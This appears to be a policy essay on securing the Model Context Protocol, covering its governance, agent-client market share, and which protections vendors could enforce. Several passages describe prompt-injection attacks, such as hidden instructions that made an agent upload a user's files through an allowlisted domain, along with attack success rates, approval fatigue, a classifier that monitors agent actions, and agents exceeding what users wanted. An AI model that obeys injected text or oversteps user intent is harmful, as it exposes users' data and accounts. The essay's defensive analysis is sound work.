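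MCP's maintainers have one practical way to change what developers do, which is through the software development kits (SDKs) they publish, ready-made code for building clients and servers. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's release announcement, puts downloads of the main kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures don't measure the number of developers. Still, a safer default in a kit would reach many programs at their next update, much as a change to Certbot reaches site owners who never chose a key size. Developers who dislike the change can keep the old version or write their own code.

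### Who governs MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that MCP would stay neutral and open and that its governance model would not change.

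Anthropic kept much of its influence because that governance model did not change. Two "lead maintainers" have the final say over MCP and serve for life. One is David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic. The other, since April 2026, is Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, according to the project's maintainer update (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A small group of core maintainers ranks below them, and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services joined it at the same time. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and the wider community has no procedure for removing a lead maintainer.

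The foundation has eight top-level members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee, while the second-tier members together elect a single board member. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. By contrast, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's protocols, ten randomly chosen participants choose who fills many of the senior positions.

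Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers or block a security measure their employers dislike. They don't accuse anyone of doing so, and they acknowledge that a small group might improve security faster than a large one. Anthropic's staff can probably get a protection they want into the specification, but Google and Microsoft, which also sit on the foundation's board, decide what their own clients enforce.

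In its 2026 reply to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, Anthropic also supported community-driven standards that would keep control away from "a few gatekeepers". Google was a gatekeeper when it labelled HTTP pages, as was Microsoft when it turned on the Windows firewall. An open protocol attracts developers partly because no company can shut them out, so the openness that helped MCP spread also limits what Anthropic can force anyone to do.

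### How many people use each client

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. By the middle of 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least once a week. The table shows the share who used each product at work. Many developers use more than one.

| Agent client | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% in January 2026 | 39% |
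| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 29% a year before | 21% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% in January 2026 | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% in January 2026 | 12% |
| OpenCode (open source) | not given | 7% |
| Antigravity (Google) | about the same in January 2026 | 6% |

Other measures put Claude Code further ahead. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the visible agent work on public GitHub to Claude Code. That exaggerates its lead, because Claude Code signs its work by default and several rivals often don't. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Claude Code and Codex together take 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding. JetBrains sells coding agents too, but its survey is the best guide to how many people use each client because it asked them directly.

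Claude Code's 39% share is smaller than Chrome's was when Chrome began to label HTTP pages. But a client that blocks servers needs less market share to influence server operators than one that only warns. Claude Code is the main coding tool of 31% of developers, so if it blocked uncertified MCP servers, a company that sells access to its server could lose nearly a third of its customers and would have good reason to get certified. A volunteer who gives a server away would lose no income, and might abandon the server rather than do the extra work.

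The bigger difference from Chrome and Windows is that users switch tools quickly. Claude Code's share doubled in about half a year, Codex's grew fivefold, and Cursor lost a third of its users. The survey shows that many developers are willing to try something new. Rojas argues that switching becomes harder once a team has built its tests and review process around one product, which may be true of some large companies. MCP makes switching easier because a server that works with one client can usually work with another. If Claude Code blocked a popular server, a developer could use it in Codex instead.

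An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would be harder to avoid. Both already belong to the foundation, and they lead the market for coding agents. However, the survey covers only programmers, so it doesn't show which clients ordinary people will use to book travel or pay bills. OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience.

### Tool directories, operating systems and open models

A browser consults its root store at every secure connection. MCP has an official registry, a public catalogue of servers, but a client doesn't have to check it before connecting. The registry's developers left source-code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions for later versions. If the registry removed a server, users could still find it elsewhere. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports that two independent directories, MCP.so and Glama, list over 21,000 and over 23,000 servers.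 A separate count found more than 70,000 potential servers in February 2026. A registry would have anything like a root store's power only if the main clients refused to connect to servers it didn't list.

Microsoft and Google could put pressure on agent tools because many agent clients run on Windows or act inside Chrome. Windows already refuses unsigned drivers by default, and Microsoft could in principle treat local MCP servers similarly, which would affect Anthropic's client as well as Microsoft's own. Both companies are also writing protocols. Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes Microsoft's NLWeb, which lets people and agents question a website in ordinary language and makes each participating site an MCP server.

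Hosting companies may matter as much for AI agent tools as they did for HTTPS. Amazon and Cloudflare run MCP servers for their customers, and a smaller company, Manufact, hosts thousands. Each could turn on a protection for all the servers it hosts without waiting for their owners. Employers can similarly manage their staff's access to MCP servers centrally, using an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, which makes login systems, are adopting the extension.

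None of this binds a person who runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own computer. With an open-source client such as OpenCode, that person can delete any check, and Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor such an agent. Few people build a version of Chromium without the HTTP warnings, although anyone can. Most users of open-source clients will probably accept the defaults too, but programmers are more likely than ordinary browser users to change them.

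### Two attempts to add a protection

In April 2026 OX Security reported a weakness in how clients start local MCP servers. The client's settings contain a command, which the official kits pass to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change the settings can therefore run any program on the computer. One proposed fix was to let clients start only verified servers, each described in a manifest file.

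Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and that client makers should add their own safeguards. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can edit a program's settings may already have other ways to do harm. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a manifest. But Anthropic had an opportunity to change a default early, while the number of servers was still growing, and it left the decision to client makers. Microsoft, by contrast, released Windows XP Service Pack 2 even though it broke dozens of programs, and left their makers to repair them.

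The July 2026 version of MCP did make one protection compulsory, at least on paper. A client may deal with several authorisation servers, which confirm who a user is and issue a login code. An attacker who runs one of these servers can try to trick the client into sending it a code that another server issued. Clients must now check which server issued a code before they use it. However, the specification only recommends that authorisation servers identify themselves, and if one doesn't, the client has nothing to check.

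The same release discouraged an older way for clients to register with servers, which many server developers lacked the expertise to set up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that tested remote servers with authorisation and found that 96.6% of them had a flaw in how they handled such registration. MCP adopted a replacement in November 2025 and formally deprecated the old method in July 2026, but it still works. The project now gives at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature, so the old method should remain until at least July 2027.

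Developers seem to have welcomed the release as a whole. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool makers had it running in production within days, though the foundation promotes MCP and was describing companies that chose to announce their support. The release also included a redesign developers had been asking for, which makes servers easier to run on many machines at once. Most of the companies quoted in the release announcement praised the redesign, and few mentioned the security changes. HTTP/2 helped HTTPS in the same way, by offering speed along with encryption. Bundling security changes with features developers want is promising for a company that can't force anyone to adopt them, but the quick response to this release doesn't show that developers would accept a security rule that brought them only extra work.

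### Whether it is still early

The July release supports the optimistic reading of MCP's timing. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the protocol's designers originally had in mind a single desktop application talking to a program on the same computer. The new version dropped the sessions that design relied on, and some developers had to rewrite their servers. HTTP's maintainers could not make a comparable change today. Agent users are still mostly technical people who expect their tools to change every few months, so a protection that breaks things will upset fewer people now than in five years.

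The pessimistic view is that vendors are already late to impose secure defaults. The internet took about two decades to reach as many connected computers as MCP had servers after 15 months. The number of tools is small compared with the web, but the share that would fail a new rule limits what a vendor can enforce. If a client had refused every server with the registration flaw, users would have lost nearly all of the servers in that test. In 2014, when about two thirds of page loads were insecure, Google planned only to label them. Bucknall and colleagues think MCP may already be so large that security is hard to add, although they haven't measured this.

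Both readings can be right about different protections. Developers still accept large changes that help them, and a new kind of server can have strict rules from the start because nobody depends on it yet. Requirements that most existing servers fail have to be introduced gradually, so somebody has to keep users through several years of warnings. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists the four priorities of the project's previous plan, from March: transport, communication between agents, governance, and readiness for large companies. Security was not a separate item, although work on authorisation continued.

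AI developers can also apply pressure by changing the model, which browser makers could not do. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, including spending on models that run inside other companies' clients. If Anthropic trains its models to be more cautious about unfamiliar tools, those clients benefit without changing their code. This protection is less dependable than a rule in the client, because attackers may still fool the model and a company that finds it too cautious can switch to another.

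## Which AI agent protections a vendor could make compulsory

An agent client could refuse to use tool servers that don't require a login, much as Chrome pressured sites that stayed on HTTP. No vendor could do the same for resistance to prompt injection, because it can't tell from a connection to another company's agent whether that agent would follow instructions hidden in a web page.

Four things made HTTPS enforceable:

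- A browser could check it automatically at every connection.
- A site either had a valid certificate or didn't, apart from a few borderline cases such as mixed content.
- Site owners could comply cheaply once certificates were free.
- Visitors got the same page over HTTPS, and sometimes got it faster.

At first, HTTPS was expensive and could break pages. Better tools largely solved both problems, but such tools can help less with a protection that outsiders cannot check.

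A vendor can make any protection compulsory in its own client by removing the option to turn it off. It can put pressure on another company only if its software can detect that the company hasn't complied. The table applies the four tests to HTTPS and to five agent protections.

| Protection | Can outsiders check it automatically? | Is it yes or no? | Is it cheap? | Does it work as well for users? |
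|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes | Nearly | Since about 2015 | Yes |
| Login to tool servers | Its presence, not its quality | Partly | Moderately | Yes for private data, no for public tools |
| Signed or listed tool servers | Yes | Yes | Signing is, reviewing isn't | Only if the tools they want are included |
| Sandbox | No | Depends on its settings | Needs upkeep | Fewer prompts, but some tools fail |
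| Approval before risky actions | No | The click is, attention isn't | Costs users' time | No |
| Resistance to prompt injection | No | No, it is a rate | No | Yes |

### Logging in to tool servers

When a client connects to a remote MCP server over HTTPS, the certificate shows which domain the client has reached. The server must still identify the caller, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in to the service and approves the access. The service then sends the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. The server should reject any request without a valid token.

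Since March 2025, MCP has required clients that use OAuth to add a step called PKCE, because somebody could steal the authorization code on its way to the client. The client generates a secret and sends a value derived from it with the login request. It must then send the secret to exchange the code for an access token, so a stolen code doesn't work without it.

Anyone can test whether a server asks for a login by sending it a request without one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 possible servers from search engines for internet-connected machines, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.6% offered their tools to anyone, 30.5% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed key or token. A much smaller scan, reported in TheVibeish's blog post *518 MCP Servers Scanned*,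 found a similar share, 41%, without a login.

Browser makers faced worse numbers than these in 2014. The scans counted servers and did not measure their use. People probably connect mostly to a few well-known services, so the share of tool calls that go to open servers may be well below 40%.

A missing login isn't always a mistake. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone look up more than 5,000 records. Censys, a company that maps the internet, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that its April 2026 scan found about 90 servers with tools whose names suggest they can run commands on the machine. Censys did not try the tools, and it suspects that one alarming server was a decoy meant to attract attackers.

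Requiring a login would make a public weather tool worse for its users, whereas a website about cats loses nothing by moving to HTTPS. A client that made logins compulsory would therefore need exceptions for tools that only give out public information. To recognise those tools, it would have to rely on descriptions written by the server's own developer.

Servers can also have a login that doesn't work properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Bucknall and colleagues cite this study for their 96.6% figure for faulty registration. The researchers had to leave out hundreds of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, because companies restricted them to their own staff or because they failed to connect. The 119 are therefore not a random sample, and the restricted servers may be safer. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let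 an attacker take over a user's account. Finding them took some manual work, which a client can't repeat at every connection. A vendor could start by requiring some login and check how well it works with occasional tests.

### Signed and listed tool servers

A developer can attach a digital signature to a tool server, so that a client can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives a yes or no, which makes the signature the closest equivalent of a website certificate for agents. An automated service of the kind Bucknall and colleagues propose could make signing nearly free.

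Signatures work best for servers that run on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's security designs and their failures, points out that a user can read a local tool's code and keep using the same version. The operator of a remote server can change what the server does after the user has approved it, and the domain will still match and the certificate will still be valid.

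For remote servers, a vendor therefore needs a list and people who keep reviewing the servers on it. Anthropic does this for its connector directory and advises users to treat everything outside it as untrusted. Reviewing takes far more work than signing. Automatic scanners could reduce that work, but they often disagree, and when researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half pointed to a real problem. A client that blocked every server with an alert would cut off many developers who had done nothing wrong.

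Refusing unlisted servers would also stop people from using most of the tens of thousands that exist, including ones companies have written for their own staff. Chrome exempts companies' private CAs from its P-256 rule to avoid a similar problem. An agent client could likewise let employers add their own servers to the list.

Even a carefully reviewed server can pass harmful text to an agent. A connector to a code-sharing site may be well built and free of malicious code, but it will still pass on a document in which a stranger has hidden instructions for the agent.

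### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, whether it has made a mistake or an attacker has taken control of it. Claude Code's sandbox uses features of the operating system. Commands can read files, but they can change only those in the project folder, and they have no network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's private keys to an attacker. Without the file limit, the agent could break out of the sandbox and get network access.

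The sandbox also saves users trouble, because the client doesn't have to ask permission for commands that can do little harm. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which gives users a reason to want it. The figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Sandboxes need upkeep, and some tools don't work inside them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Some MCP servers couldn't run inside the virtual machine because they needed databases on the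 user's real computer. Anthropic moved the main agent program and the local MCP servers outside, and kept the virtual machine for running code. Companies' security software still can't inspect what happens inside it.

An agent's sandbox may cover only part of what the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but MCP servers and the client's own file tools run outside it. Settings can also leave gaps. Cowork could contact only approved domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own service. The sandbox was working as Anthropic had designed it, but an outsider reported that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

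Willison (2026), an independent developer, praised Anthropic's description of its sandboxes because most makers document theirs too poorly for him to know how far to trust them. Anthropic has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox. But a bank that receives a request from an agent can't tell whether the agent is running in that sandbox, a weaker one or none.

Microsoft and Apple are in a better position because their operating systems could block any agent client from running outside a sandbox. Phones already restrict apps this way. On a desktop computer, such a rule would break many of the local tools that make agents useful to programmers.

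### Approval before risky actions

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for the user's permission before it acts. The client can record that it showed the prompt and that somebody clicked, but not whether the person thought about the request.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97% in August. As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to a question about the whole task than to one about a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

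A controlled experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated.

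Anthropic now leaves most approvals to a second model. In auto mode, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's next action, and blocks the action if it is dangerous and the user hasn't authorised it. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so they can't affect its decision. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans, though users who had set a different default kept it.

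The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

If every client had to ask a person before each risky action, agents could no longer work unattended, and users would probably approve nearly everything. Compulsory approval makes more sense for a few serious actions, such as large payments. A bank can confirm a payment with the customer directly, for instance through its own app, so that it has its own record of the approval and doesn't depend on the agent client.

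### Resistance to prompt injection

AI developers defend against prompt injection by training models to ignore instructions in the material they read, scanning that material for suspicious text, and comparing the agent's next action with what the user asked for. Each defence makes attacks less likely to work, but some can still get past all of them. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

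Results have improved quickly since then. In the table, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 alone come from a later Decoder article. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 and, in a June article, those for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's own test appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The last two rows come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

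| Model | Published | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% on one try, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Agent that operates a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 tries |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Browser agent | 31.5% of tries without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | None |
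| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 tries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | OpenAI's own hidden instructions | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | August 2026 | Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, with auto mode | August 2026 | Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | None in 720 tries |

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions. OpenAI likewise calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

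The tests differ too much for their figures to support a ranking. All 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only connectors and attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The Trajectory Labs test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated the automatic review that the test used.

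The number of tries also matters. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some targets therefore seem to have resisted the attack however often it was tried, but attackers who made 100 tries still succeeded in most cases.

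A model may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. Zero successes in 720 independent tries would rule out rates above about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, so if the repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the test rules out only rates above about 4%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 different attacks that all fail. Even at a rate of 0.1%, if a million agents each met one such attack, about 1,000 of the attacks would succeed.

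Resistance to prompt injection is therefore more like the SDL than like HTTPS. Training and scanning make failures rarer, as threat models and code review were meant to do for flaws in Windows. Another company can't confirm an agent's resistance by connecting to it, just as customers couldn't see how many flaws remained in Windows Server 2003. Published failure rates also depend on how hard testers looked for failures, and most come from the developer itself. Anthropic or OpenAI can hold back its own model if the rate is too high, but neither can program its client to detect that another company's agent is vulnerable.

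### Whether tests, certificates or liability could help

Independent laboratories could test agents far more easily than outsiders could test the SDL, because anyone who can buy access to a model can attack it and publish the results. Windows customers had to rely mostly on Microsoft's own figures.

Certificate authorities are a precedent for letting software check the results of such tests. Browser makers judge a CA's security by audits and incident reports, so the browser only has to check a signature. A laboratory could similarly attack a particular version of an agent client with a particular model and, if few enough attacks succeeded, sign a statement saying so. The client would present the statement when it connected, and a bank could refuse clients without one. This would be one way to carry out the certification that Chan and colleagues propose. It would also be easier than reviewing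 every tool server, because a handful of clients have most of the users.

Some of the necessary testing already happens. Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic its 72 scenarios beforehand. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier with one set of attacks it shared with Anthropic and another it kept secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret matters because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without making the model much safer.

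Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published the result in a product announcement. Certificate authorities also pay their auditors, but browser makers decide whether the audits are good enough, and nobody has that role for AI agents yet.

A certificate for a client would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the model, so it would need a short lifetime, like those from Let's Encrypt. Someone could remove the protections from an open-source client and copy its certificate. Some computers have hardware that can sign a report of what software is running. Services that required this report would make such copying harder, but they would shut out people who had modified their clients for good reasons.

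Official work has not gone that far. Anthropic points companies to a NIST project on identity and authorisation for agents, to guidance from six government agencies, led by Australia's, on adopting agents, and to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST project could help with logins to tool servers. Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how a company manages its AI, not how often attacks on a product succeed.

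Liability could work without any check at the connection. A developer that had to pay for the harm its agent caused would have a reason to reduce the failure rate even if nobody else could measure it. A 2024 EU directive goes partway towards this by extending strict product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include the results of its own security tests. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files. If an agent leaks a company's customer list or pays a forged invoice, the company has to rely on its contract with the developer, and the developer usually wrote the terms.
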